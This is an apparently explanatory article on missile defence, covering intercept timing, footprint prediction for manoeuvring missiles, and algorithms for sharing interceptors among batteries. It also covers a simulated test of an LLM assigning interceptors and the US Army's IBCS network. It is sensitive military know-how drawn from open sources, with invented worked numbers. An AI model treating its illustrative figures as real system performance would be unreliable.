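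A threat that the system wrongly ignores, or fails to stop, can kill people. In May 2023 an Iron Dome interceptor missed a rocket, which struck a home in Rehovot and killed one person. Fabian (2023), in *IDF: Iron Dome malfunction to blame for deadly Rehovot rocket strike*, reports that the military blamed a technical fault in the interceptor, so threat evaluation was not at fault. A week earlier, however, the system had failed to activate in Sderot. The military accepts some false alarms because one death is a far greater loss than 20 wasted interceptors.

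### Missiles and drones that can turn

This method fails against drones, cruise missiles and manoeuvring ballistic missiles because they can change course. More echoes help the computer measure such a weapon's position and speed more accurately, but they cannot show where it will turn next.

An object with a sideways acceleration of a for t seconds moves about ½at² off its original line. If a missile flying at 2 km per second turns at 2 g, twice the acceleration of gravity, it is nearly 1 km off its line after 10 seconds and nearly 9 km off after 30. The computer therefore has to consider a footprint, the whole area that the missile can still reach, instead of a small ellipse.

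A footprint may contain several cities as well as empty land, so some researchers try to infer which target the attacker has chosen. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) uses neural networks to forecast the paths of missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. It cites work on predicting the footprints of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, and on inferring their targets. Unlike a calculation based only on the laws of motion, such a forecast depends on the attacker behaving as in the training examples, and an attacker can choose a route that no earlier missile has flown.

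Iron Dome's selective fire saves fewer interceptors against drones than against rockets. A rocket predicted to hit a field will land in or near it, but a drone heading for the same field may turn towards a town a minute later. Software can rank drones by distance from defended places, speed and current course, but it has to keep revising the ranking. Drones are slow, however, so the crew can often watch one for a while before firing.

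A weapon that can turn can sometimes still be intercepted, because the computer can correct the interceptor's course throughout the flight and the forecast only has to be good for the last few seconds before they meet. Buc (1988), in *Development of a Hit-to-Kill Guidance Algorithm for Kinetic Energy Weapons*, simulated an interceptor flying at 2,000 metres per second against an aircraft flying at 500 metres per second in a tight 9 g turn. The computer kept recalculating the intercept point, and the interceptor hit the aircraft within 12 seconds from a starting distance of 20 km. The simulation was simple and left out radar errors, but it shows why a moving intercept point is easier to handle than an unknown destination.

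A ballistic missile with a cluster warhead follows a predictable path until the warhead opens and releases dozens of small bombs, which spread out as they fall. Iranian cluster warheads open at a height of about 7 to 8 km, according to Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*. Below that height, the battery has dozens of targets and can intercept only a few. The computer therefore has to compare the whole area over which the bombs will scatter with the map, and the interceptor should reach the missile before the warhead opens.

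### Which batteries can reach the target?

Suppose a missile will pass through a point 12 km above the ground in 30 seconds. Battery A is 15 km from the spot directly below that point, and battery B is 30 km from it. Interceptors fly at an average of 1 km per second and leave the launcher 3 seconds after the order.

The interceptor flies along the sloping side of a right-angled triangle. From A, the distance is √(15² + 12²), or 19.2 km, so the flight takes 19.2 seconds. With the 3-second delay, A needs 22.2 seconds and must give the order within 7.8 seconds. From B, the distance is √(30² + 12²), or 32.3 km. B needs 35.3 seconds, so it should have given the order 5.3 seconds ago. In general,

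latest order = time until the target arrives − flight time of the interceptor − launch delay

and a negative result means that the battery cannot reach that point in time.

An interceptor accelerates while its motor burns and then slows down, more quickly in the thick air near the ground. In the Aegis test that Landis describes, the ship's computer looked up the interceptor's flight time in stored tables, by distance and height. An operator entered the intended interception height. When the current time plus the flight time equalled the target's arrival time at the interception point, the computer would prompt an operator to launch. The plan allowed about 280 seconds between the engagement order and the launch, because the target had to climb into space and start falling again before reaching that point.

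Battery B may still be able to hit the missile at another point on its path. Suppose both batteries lie ahead of the missile, which descends 1 km and comes 1 km closer every second.

| Height of intercept point | Time until the missile gets there | Latest order for A | Latest order for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km | 30 s | 7.8 s from now | 5.3 s ago |
| 8 km | 34 s | 17.4 s from now | 3.8 s from now |
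| 4 km | 38 s | 26.9 s from now | 12.6 s from now |

The computer can also calculate the earliest possible interception directly. Buc gives the equation for a target moving in a straight line at constant speed. Let **r** be the target's position relative to the launcher when the interceptor leaves, **u** the target's velocity and v the interceptor's speed. They meet after t seconds if |**r** + **u**t| = vt, which becomes

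(u² − v²)t² + 2(**r**·**u**)t + r² = 0

If B gives the order now, its interceptor leaves in 3 seconds, when the missile is 57 km away along the ground and 39 km up. The equation is then t² − 192t + 4,770 = 0, and its smaller solution is 29.3 seconds, so B's interceptor meets the missile at a height of 9.7 km. If A gives the order now, its interceptor meets the missile at 15.2 km.

In this example the missile flies at 1.4 km per second and the interceptors at only 1 km per second, but they can still hit it because it is flying towards them. Buc shows that an interceptor can reach its target from every direction only if it is faster than the target. A slower one has to start roughly in the target's path. Ynet's *Heavy warhead missiles slam into Dimona and Arad after interceptors failure*, an early account of the March 2026 strikes, describes footage of an apparent last attempt with Iron Dome.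 In the footage, the interceptor looked slower than the warhead, which was falling at about five times the speed of sound. Iron Dome has little time to correct its aim against such a target because it works in the bottom layer.

Flight time also sets a minimum distance for interception. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, written after the Gaza fighting of May 2021, Joanna van der Merwe writes that Iron Dome cannot intercept rockets whose flight is too short. By the flight-time formula, a rocket fired from 4 km away at 45 degrees lands after about 29 seconds. If detection, tracking, launch, interceptor flight and the safety margin take 28 seconds, as assumed earlier for a rocket fired from 10 km, the crew has less than a second to decide. Four kilometres is also the lower limit usually quoted for Iron Dome, though the match is partly luck because the step times are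 assumptions.

A battery's reach depends on how far its interceptors can fly and where its launchers stand. In 1993 the US Army changed Patriot so that launchers could stand up to 10 km from the radar. This reportedly increased the area a battery could defend from 10–20 square kilometres to roughly 50–100, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. With its launcher 10 km closer to the missile, B could reach the 12 km point if it got the order within 3.7 seconds.

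A battery's radar can limit its reach more than its interceptors do. A Patriot radar faces one way and does not rotate during a fight, so the battery needs another radar to track a missile outside its sector. In October 2020, a Patriot battery used data from THAAD to intercept a target at a greater distance than usual, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The track must also be accurate enough for the interceptor's seeker to find the target. In the Aegis test, the part that hits the target was to separate 24 seconds before the collision and then start searching for it. Engineers therefore added up the errors of the radar, the clocks and the navigation equipment to check that the target would be in the seeker's view.

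These limits make the area a battery can defend much smaller than its range suggests. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* lists a defended area of up to 150 square kilometres for one battery. A circle of that area has a radius of about 7 km, although the system can stop rockets fired from 70 km away.

### What does "choosing the angle" mean?

In the example, the launcher at A does not have to point straight at the 12 km point, because the interceptor turns after launch. The straight line between them rises at about 39 degrees, since the tangent of that angle is 12/15. Descriptions of automated air defence sometimes suggest, however, that the computer chooses the best angle at which to fire.

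Patriot launchers can swing up to 110 degrees to either side, but they always rise to the same angle, which the 1987 manual gives as 38 degrees. The line from A happens to rise at nearly that angle. The line from B to the 8 km point rises at only 17 degrees, but B's launcher would still be raised to 38. Army Recognition's *M901 launching station* states that the launcher needs no precise aiming before a launch, so aiming does not delay the shot. The US Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual, requires the crew to position and align the launcher precisely, above all against ballistic missiles, but the crew does this while setting up the battery, not for each target.

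Photographs of Iron Dome and David's Sling show launch boxes raised close to upright. A nearly vertical launch lets one launcher defend in every direction without turning, but the interceptor loses a little time and energy tipping over towards its target.

The computer sends the direction to the interceptor as data. A Patriot interceptor receives its first guidance instructions during the countdown. The Aegis interceptor in Landis's account launches from a vertical tube. Its instructions include the direction it should be flying when the booster separates, about 6.5 seconds after launch, and its own steering system turns it that way. The computer calculates this direction from the predicted intercept point, so choosing the angle mostly means choosing where to meet the target.

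### Where should the interception happen?

Intercepting a missile early, at high altitude, leaves time for a second shot and can stop a cluster warhead before it opens. In the example, A has 17.4 seconds to give an order that will stop the missile at 8 km or higher, while B has 3.8 seconds. Intercepting later, at a lower altitude, gives the radar more time to improve the track and lets the crew confirm that the missile is heading for a defended place. It also puts the missile within reach of more batteries.

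The choice also affects where the debris falls. Fragments keep some of the missile's forward speed. Heavy pieces travel farthest, while light ones slow down quickly and drop more steeply. If the missile in the example is intercepted 12 km up, it is still 12 km short of its impact point along the ground. Most of the debris will fall along that stretch, except for pieces thrown sideways by the explosion or the wind. An interception at 4 km concentrates the debris in the last 4 km, which may be over the city that the battery is defending. Good software would therefore also compare the debris area with the map, and might choose a slightly later interception over fields rather than an earlier one over a suburb.

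When Arrow 3 hits a missile in space, most of the debris and any small bombs burn up on the way down, according to Ynet's article on the Dimona and Arad strikes. David's Sling intercepts missiles at lower altitudes, and Israeli security officials criticised its wider use against Iranian missiles partly because debris and small bombs from its interceptions hit the ground in many places.

Large fragments can become new threats, each with its own track and predicted impact point. In July 2026, Iron Dome fired at pieces of a Jordan-bound Iranian missile that Aegis had intercepted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Air Force fires Iron Dome at fragments from Iranian missile*.

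## How are interceptors shared out among the batteries?

Once the computer has worked out which batteries can reach each threat, the battle manager must divide a limited stock of interceptors among the threats. If it handled the threats one at a time, in order of arrival, it might fire an interceptor at a small rocket and have nothing suitable left for a ballistic missile a few seconds later. Weapon-target assignment considers all the threats and interceptors together to find the plan with the smallest expected loss. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

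### The formula

Let i stand for a battery and j for a threat. A Patriot battery that holds both GEM-T and PAC-3 MSE interceptors counts as two batteries here, one for each type. The formula uses four quantities:

- Vⱼ is the value of threat j, meaning the loss to expect if nobody fires at it. In the terms used earlier for Iron Dome, it is p × L, the chance that the threat hits a defended place times the harm a hit would do.
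- kᵢⱼ is the kill probability of one interceptor from battery i against threat j.
- Wᵢ is the number of interceptors that battery i has ready.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors that battery i fires at threat j.

The software knows the first three and has to choose the fourth. It looks for the whole numbers xᵢⱼ that minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − kᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every battery i, and xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever battery i cannot reach threat j within its engagement window. Σⱼ means adding up over all threats, and Πᵢ means multiplying over all batteries. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, use the same formula with other letters.

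The product is the chance that all the interceptors fired at a threat miss. If one interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8 and another 0.7, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. For a threat with a value of 10, the expected loss is 0.6.

Each extra interceptor fired at the same threat saves less than the one before. If each interceptor has a 0.8 probability of a kill and the threat would cause a loss of 10 by getting through, the first interceptor cuts the expected loss by 8, the second by 1.6 and the third by 0.32. The best plan therefore tends to spread interceptors over several threats.

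Multiplying the interceptors' chances of missing is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose that one time in ten the track is so poor that no interceptor can hit, and that otherwise each hits 89 times in 100. A single interceptor has a kill probability of about 0.8, but two both miss 11 percent of the time, not the 4 percent that multiplying gives. A formula that assumes independence therefore overstates the value of a second shot.

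### A worked example

Suppose a ballistic missile, a cruise missile and a rocket are approaching a city, and Patriot, David's Sling and Iron Dome each have one interceptor ready. The numbers here are invented.

| | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Kill probability, Patriot | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Kill probability, David's Sling | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
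| Kill probability, Iron Dome | 0 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

If no system fires, the expected loss is 19. The next table compares three plans. Each cell shows which system fires at the threat and the expected loss that remains.

| Plan | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile | Rocket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Patriot: 2.0 | David's Sling: 1.2 | Iron Dome: 0.45 | **3.65** |
| Rocket first | David's Sling: 3.0 | Iron Dome: 3.6 | Patriot: 0.3 | **6.9** |
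| Two interceptors at the ballistic missile | Patriot and David's Sling: 0.6 | None: 6.0 | Iron Dome: 0.45 | **7.05** |

In the "rocket first" plan, the rocket arrives before the other threats and the software picks Patriot, which is slightly more likely than Iron Dome to stop it. That choice cuts the loss from the rocket by only 0.15. But David's Sling then has to take the ballistic missile, which leaves only Iron Dome for the cruise missile. The loss from those two threats rises by 3.4, and the chance of stopping all three falls from 54 percent to 25 percent.

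*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds a rule that the defence must stop certain threats with at least a set probability. If the commander demands a 90 percent chance of stopping the ballistic missile, Patriot alone is not enough. One interceptor from Patriot and one from David's Sling together reach 94 percent, but the cruise missile then gets through unopposed, and the total expected loss almost doubles.

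Norkin also adds the cost of the interceptors to the expected loss. If one unit of value stands for $1 million, and an interceptor costs $4.4 million for Patriot, $1 million for David's Sling and $50,000 for Iron Dome, the best plan stays the same. Patriot would hold its fire only if its interceptor were valued at more than $5.8 million, which a commander might decide if few were left. In that case, David's Sling would fire at the ballistic missile, and no battery would fire at the cruise missile.

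### When one leaker is enough

The formula adds up the losses threat by threat. This suits rockets that each damage one building in a city, but not an attack in which a single missile that gets through destroys the whole target. Metler, Preston and Hofmann (1990), in *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager*, studied such attacks for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against nuclear missiles. They assigned a value to each defended place and assumed that the place survives only if the defence stops every missile aimed at it.

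Suppose two missiles are heading for each of two sites worth 10, and the defence has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8. If it fires one interceptor to defend each site, it saves nothing, because the other missile destroys the site anyway. If it fires both to defend one site, one against each missile, that site has a 64 percent chance of surviving, which saves 6.4 on average. The threat-by-threat formula, with a value of 5 for each missile, would give both plans the same score.

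The software therefore has to choose which places to abandon. Metler and colleagues describe a method called King-of-the-Hill, which starts by trying to defend everything. It then drops the place that gains the least expected value per interceptor, redistributes the freed interceptors, and repeats this as long as the total expected value keeps rising. They tested it on attacks with about 1,000 threats and 180 defended places, and had to refine it because the total sometimes fell and then rose again.

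### Why is the best plan hard to find?

If the defence fires all three interceptors in the example, it has 27 possible plans, and a computer can try them all. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats, it has 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible plans. A computer checking a billion plans per second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

A problem can have many possible plans and still be easy to solve. If each threat may receive only one interceptor, the task is a simple matching, like giving 20 workers one job each. The Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, finds the best matching in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the size, so 20 pairs take thousands of steps. The algorithm relies on the value of each pair being fixed in advance, but in weapon-target assignment, the value of firing at a threat depends on which other interceptors are already flying at it.

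Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete when framed as the question of whether any plan keeps the expected loss below a given figure. A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but no known method always finds such a plan quickly when there are many weapons and targets. A fast method for this problem would also solve every other NP-complete problem quickly, including many in scheduling and logistics.

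The proof concerns the worst cases as the problem grows, so it does not mean that a computer will struggle with a particular attack by 60 missiles on 6 batteries. Ahuja and colleagues also list two special cases with exact solutions, one where all the interceptors are identical and one where each threat can receive at most one interceptor.

### Greedy rules, exact methods and search

A greedy rule builds a plan one interceptor at a time, each time choosing the pairing of interceptor and threat that most reduces the expected loss. In the worked example, it first assigns Patriot to the ballistic missile, reducing the expected loss by 8, then David's Sling to the cruise missile (4.8) and Iron Dome to the rocket (2.55). These assignments form the best plan. With 6 batteries, 60 threats and 60 interceptors, the rule makes about 22,000 comparisons, which take a modern processor well under a hundredth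 of a second.

A greedy rule can produce a poor plan because earlier assignments are never revised. Suppose missile A has a value of 10 and missile B a value of 9. Patriot has a kill probability of 0.8 against both, while David's Sling has 0.75 against A and cannot reach B. The rule assigns Patriot to A because that prevents the most expected loss immediately. David's Sling can then only add a second shot at A, and B gets through, for an expected loss of 9.5. Assigning Patriot to B and David's Sling to A would have reduced the expected loss to 4.3. Still, a greedy plan always prevents at least half as much expected loss as the best plan.

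Integer programming can find the best plan and prove it is the best. Standard solvers work most easily with sums, so the first step is to turn the product of miss chances into a sum by taking logarithms. An interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8 adds 1.61 to a threat's score, and one with 0.7 adds 1.20. The chance that both miss is e to the power of minus 2.81, or 0.06 as before. The software then approximates the curve that links the score to the expected loss with short straight lines. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) describe such approximate problems as relatively easy to solve, even when large.

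The solver uses branch and bound to prove that a plan is the best. It divides the possible plans into groups and calculates a limit for each group that no plan in the group can beat. If a group's limit is worse than the best plan found so far, the solver discards the whole group without examining its plans.

Search methods start with a reasonable plan and try to improve it by exchanging interceptors between threats. In the worked example, a search could start from the "rocket first" plan and swap the targets of Patriot and David's Sling, which cuts the expected loss from 6.9 to 5.9. Swapping the targets of David's Sling and Iron Dome then cuts it to 3.65. The search method of Ahuja and colleagues can move interceptors among up to eight threats in one exchange. It stops when it finds no exchange that helps, but a better plan may still exist.

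Ahuja and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 2003 desktop computer. The table shows how long their fastest exact method took for each problem size.

| Interceptors | Threats | Exact method | Search | Search result compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.9 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds | Equal |
| 40 | 40 | 51 seconds | 0.02 seconds | Equal |
| 80 | 40 | 12 hours | 0.1 seconds | Equal |
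| 80 | 80 | 16 hours | 0.2 seconds | 0.0003 percent worse |
| 80 | 160 | 0.06 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Equal |

The exact method was fast with 80 interceptors and 160 threats, probably because few threats warrant a second interceptor when interceptors are so scarce, which makes the problem close to one-to-one matching. The allocation can therefore be easier to calculate for an attack with more missiles than the defence has interceptors than for a smaller attack.

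*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) presents an exact method that takes seconds to solve problems that used to take hours. It also handles 10,000 interceptors and 10,000 threats on a laptop. The method treats each possible group of interceptors for a threat as one option, starts with a few groups, and adds only those that could improve the plan.

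Extra practical rules can make even a small problem slow to solve again. In *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Shin, Lee and Choi (2019) simulated two launchers 500 metres apart that defend one place. The solver took 0.1 seconds for 6 incoming missiles and 2.4 seconds for 12. They then required the interceptors to stay at least 50 metres apart and out of view of each other's seekers, since a seeker might home in on a friendly interceptor. With these rules, the solver took three hours for 6 missiles and more than eight hours for 12.

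The solver spent most of that time proving that its plan was the best. It found the plan for 6 missiles within 100 seconds and the plan for 12 within 15 minutes. That is still too slow for a crew that has half a minute to decide, so a real system with such rules would have to accept a good plan without proof that it is the best. It could also check in advance which pairs of shots interfere, as Shin and colleagues did before they ran the solver.

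For the basic problem, computing a plan within a tiny fraction of a percent of the best took about 0.2 seconds on hardware more than 20 years old. Even in the earlier example of a rocket from 10 km away, this calculation would use little of the crew's 17 seconds to decide.

### Sharing without a central computer

These methods assume that one computer has all the data. If an attack destroys the command post or jams its radio links, the batteries have to agree among themselves how to allocate interceptors. In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) propose doing this by auction. The team includes researchers from Adelaide University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

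Each unit knows the kill probabilities and costs of its own weapons, but not those of other units. It bids for a threat by announcing how much its shot would improve the overall result. The units pass the bids on to their neighbours, and the highest bid for each threat wins. Units can accept bids for different threats in the same round because the savings can be added together. After each round, the remaining units bid again, taking into account the shots already promised.

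In the worked example, Patriot would bid 8 for the ballistic missile and David's Sling would bid 7, while Iron Dome would bid 2.55 for the rocket. Patriot and Iron Dome would win the first round. In the second, David's Sling would bid 4.8 for the cruise missile, which would complete the best plan.

In simulations, Mammadov and colleagues' auction produced better plans with fewer messages than two earlier methods for sharing out tasks without a central controller. Such an auction works only if the batteries have matched their tracks, so that they all use the same name for each threat.

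### When more threats are on the way

So far, we have assumed that all the threats are present at the start and that the defence fires once. In the dynamic version of the problem, threats keep arriving, the defence sees the results of its shots, and an interceptor fired now can't be used later. The best plan minimises the sum of the losses now and the losses expected in the rest of the attack.

Suppose Patriot has one interceptor left and no other battery can reach an approaching cruise missile with a value of 6. Firing saves 0.7 × 6, or 4.2. If Patriot holds its fire and a ballistic missile with a value of 10 arrives before new interceptors do, using the interceptor then would save 0.8 × 10, or 8. Patriot should therefore hold its fire if the chance of that happening is above 4.2/8, or about 53 percent.

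The answer changes if David's Sling is also firing at the cruise missile, because the expected loss is then already down to 1.2 and a Patriot shot would reduce it by only another 0.84. In that case, Patriot should hold its fire if the chance of a later ballistic missile is above about 11 percent. A battery therefore needs to know what its neighbours are doing to decide sensibly how many interceptors to keep in reserve.

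Dynamic programming can solve such problems exactly by working backwards from the end of the attack and calculating the value of every possible stock of interceptors at every stage. But 6 batteries with up to 16 interceptors each have about 24 million possible combinations of stock, and the software would have to evaluate each one against every possible set of threats. The method also needs a forecast of what the enemy will fire next, and the enemy tries to keep its plans secret.

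Simple rules may do almost as well as the best possible policy. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defence that fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and then sees which threats have survived. It considers three aims: destroying all the threats as soon as possible, destroying them all by a deadline, and wasting as few interceptors as possible on threats already destroyed. For groups of up to seven threats, the researchers calculated the best possible policy and compared simpler ones with it.

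Greedy rules designed for each aim came within about 1 percent of the best policy. Spreading interceptors evenly over the surviving threats was on average no more than 15 percent worse than the best. It matched the best policy when all the threats were equally hard to hit, and did worst when some were much harder to hit than others. This method needs no kill probabilities, so it is a reasonable fallback when a new type of missile appears.

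Chen and colleagues also found that with two threats and a distant deadline, the best first round is to fire all but one of the interceptors at the harder threat. The easier threat can wait because a later round will probably stop it, but only if it will still be within reach.

The model's aim of reducing waste helps to save interceptors, but it leaves out the hardest part of a long war, deciding how many to keep for later attacks. It assumes that all the threats are present from the start, and that the defence gets a fresh supply of interceptors for every round and must fire all of them.

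In *Optimizing VLS Firing Policy*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Templin (2021) searched for the cheapest sequences in which a ship could fire several types of interceptor at one missile and still reach a required chance of stopping it. With a single type, each salvo in the cheapest sequence is at least as large as the one before, because a hit by an early salvo makes the later ones unnecessary. The model assumes that the crew can always tell whether a shot has hit.

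### Can a learned planner do better?

Computer scientists have tried machine learning on weapon-target assignment since at least 1989, when they used a neural network. A learned planner practises on thousands of simulated attacks until it can propose a plan directly. This could help most in the dynamic version of the problem, where the planner could learn roughly how much an interceptor saved now will be worth later. But an enemy may attack differently from the simulations.

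A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, needs no such special training. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tested whether one could share out interceptors during an attack. They simulated ten interceptors, ten incoming weapons and three defended places on a flat map. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model now well behind the best.

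At regular intervals, the program sent the model a written description of the situation. The description listed the distances and closing speeds between interceptors and targets, the time until each target would arrive, a threat level for each target, a priority for each defended place and the previous plan. The model had to reply with a list of ten numbers assigning each interceptor a target. The program checked the format and prompted the model again if the list was faulty. After repeated errors, it would switch to the Hungarian algorithm or integer programming.

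All ten interceptors hit their targets before any target reached a defended place, and the last hit came within 290 simulated seconds. Each request took one to two seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that the Hungarian algorithm, integer programming and an auction performed about as well in the same scenario.

This result gives no reason to replace the older methods. The Hungarian algorithm can match ten interceptors with ten targets in far less than a thousandth of a second, and it always finds the best matching for the scores it is given. The simulation was also easy, because the targets flew straight and there was an interceptor already in the air for each one. The program drew up the first plan with the Hungarian algorithm or at random, then instructed the model to keep the previous plan unless a change was clearly better. A run that started from the Hungarian plan would therefore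 mainly test whether the model left a good plan alone.

Autenrieb and Ostermann see the language model's advantage in working without preset weights. In the usual methods, an engineer has to choose in advance how much weight to give to distance, speed and priority, and weights that suit one attack may suit another badly. The model was still given general preferences, such as favouring short distances and protecting high-priority places, and somebody had to choose the threat levels and priorities. How the model balances them is also harder to inspect than a formula.

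A newer language model might be faster or handle unusual situations better, but it cannot beat the best plan for a given set of values and kill probabilities. If classical software finds that plan in a fraction of a second, the language model would add little to the calculation itself. It could be more useful for explaining a plan to the operator or flagging an input that no longer makes sense, but the experiment tested neither use. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave thorough comparisons with other methods, and targets that take evasive action, to later work.

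### Who supplies the numbers?

The defending side sets a value for each place it defends. *Analysis and Design of a Cooperative Weapon Assignment Module* (Brown, 2006) describes assignment software for a missile defence that includes Patriot and the ship-based Aegis system. The software's inputs include a list of defended places with their values, and the rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may fire. Commanders can agree on such a list before the fighting starts, when they have time to debate it.

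The values assigned to defended sites matter most when interceptors run short. Suppose one Patriot interceptor is left, one missile is heading for an air base and another for a suburb, and the kill probabilities are equal. If the base has a value of 10 and the suburb 9.9, the software will always use the interceptor to defend the base, even if the difference came from rounding. Choosing between aircraft and residents is a political and moral judgement that a better algorithm cannot make more accurate.

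Values can also become outdated. The aircraft may have left the base, or people from another town may have taken shelter in the suburb. For a drone that can still turn, the software has to combine the values of several possible targets. If the drone has a 30 percent chance of heading for a town worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of heading for a base worth 6, and will otherwise hit an empty field, the drone's value is 4.2. Brown's description of the problem assumes that the defence knows which place each threat is aimed at.

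Kill probabilities come from flight tests, simulations and combat, and the real figures are secret. Ahuja and colleagues therefore used random numbers, with kill probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 and target values between 25 and 100. The run times they report are for problems of that kind. The calculation may be easier in a real battle, where many kill probabilities are zero because the battery cannot reach the threat.

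Even a military with its own test data may not know a kill probability precisely. If 20 of 25 test shots hit, the best estimate is 0.8, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.93. In the worked example, Patriot should take the ballistic missile only if its kill probability against that missile is above 0.64, and should swap targets with David's Sling if it is below that. So 25 test shots would not quite be enough to determine which system should fire at which missile, and an enemy can change the best assignment by adding decoys or a new warhead.

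A wrong kill probability sometimes does little harm. If Patriot's true figure were 0.6, the original plan would leave an expected loss of 5.65, and the exchange would reduce it only to 5.25. The original plan would still be about 8 percent worse than the best one, whereas the fast search fell short by only 0.0003 percent with 80 interceptors and 80 threats. Better measurements of how well each interceptor works would therefore improve the defence more than a better way to calculate the plan.

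## Which command systems make the choice today, and where is machine learning used?

An allocation plan is useful only if a command post can see all the threats and give orders to all the batteries. The US Army has spent more than a decade building a command system that connects different radars and launchers. Israel coordinates its missile defense layers from a command level above the batteries and keeps most of the details secret.

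### How a Patriot battery reports to its battalion

A Patriot battery normally uses its own radar, control station and launchers. The radar sends data to the control station, which calculates the intercept point and sends the launch command to the launchers. Over a data link, the station reports the battery's tracks, engagements and remaining interceptors to the battalion's control post, which sends back a combined picture from all its batteries. The battalion post can also assign a target to one battery and tell the others not to engage it, so that two batteries do not fire at the same missile.

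The battalion can share out targets this way, but not radars or launchers. Suppose battery A is tracking a missile that battery B's launchers are better placed to stop. The battalion can assign the missile to B, but B's own radar has to find and follow it before B can fire. If the missile comes from behind B's radar or stays below its horizon, B cannot fire at it. According to Shank, the retired American colonel, if B's radar breaks down, B's launchers cannot be used unless A is close enough to take control of them.

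### How IBCS separates radars from launchers

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman builds, is meant to remove this restriction. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a single network of Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and smaller Sentinel air-surveillance radars. An interface kit connects each of them, either through a command post called an engagement operations centre or through a relay that extends the network.

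Every radar that detects a missile sends its data to the network. Software combines the data into one track, so all the command posts see the same picture. The software then searches the network for the best weapon, whichever battery owns it. After someone orders the launch, the network carries the command to that weapon's launcher.

This can give a battery much more time. In the earlier example of a low-flying cruise missile, the battery's own radar first sees the missile about 42 km away, 168 seconds before it arrives. A second radar of the same height, placed 30 km closer to the attacker, sees it two minutes earlier, when it is 72 km from the battery. IBCS lets the battery prepare its shot from the second radar's track and launch once the missile comes within reach. Without IBCS, the battery could be warned two minutes earlier but would still have to wait for its own radar to see the missile.

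The separation was clearest in a November 2022 test, when IBCS intercepted a cruise missile target with a Patriot interceptor but no Patriot radar in the network, according to European Security & Defence's *Northrop Grumman's IBCS approved for full rate production* (2023). Other sensors had to supply the whole track.

The Army's slogan for IBCS is "any sensor, best weapon". Williams, the technical director of the office that manages IBCS, writes in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (2026) that the software looks for the most effective weapon against each threat and saves advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. He does not explain how it ranks the weapons. "Any sensor" is an exaggeration, because engineers first have to connect each type of radar, and its track must be accurate enough to guide an interceptor.

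### What the tests have shown

IBCS failed a user trial in 2016, which delayed the programme by several years, according to Janes. In the repeat trial in 2020, soldiers connected two Patriot radars, two Sentinel radars, Patriot launchers, two battery command posts and two battalion command posts. Seven relays linked them across an area 70 km wide, and the soldiers shot down their targets. The Pentagon then allowed production to begin.

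The latest well-described flight test took place on 2 October 2025 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Pierce (2025) reports in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* that soldiers from a Patriot battalion used IBCS to track two manoeuvring cruise missiles, identify them as hostile and destroy each with the first interceptor fired at it. The Army describes the setting as "contested", which usually means jamming or other interference.

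Two hits are weak evidence of a high success rate. If each interceptor had a kill probability of only 0.7, both would still hit 49 percent of the time. The test also had only two targets, so the software had little to allocate.

The Army tests large attacks mainly by simulation. Soldiers use the real software and equipment while computers generate the incoming missiles. Pierce calls the October flight the culmination of the Army's follow-on test of IBCS, but DOT&E expected the simulated part to continue into early 2026. Faults in the simulation tools had delayed the start of the test in June 2025, and the programme could not fix all of them, so some simulated battles had to be repeated. DOT&E had recommended better simulation tools in each of its three previous annual reports.

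The Army intended to use these results to decide whether to issue IBCS to its Patriot battalions and send it to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. DOT&E planned to classify its assessment, as it did with its first one in 2023. In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, an entry from the previous year's report, DOT&E urged the Army to correct the deficiencies found in that first assessment but did not name them.

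Supporters of IBCS cite its flight-test record. *IBCS at the Crossroads* (Laird, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for buying the system faster, gives one count of 32 successes in 32 flights and another of 41 in 41. Even the smaller count is good evidence that the network can guide interceptors to targets in planned tests, but it does not show how well the software allocates interceptors in a large attack.

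### Where IBCS is in service

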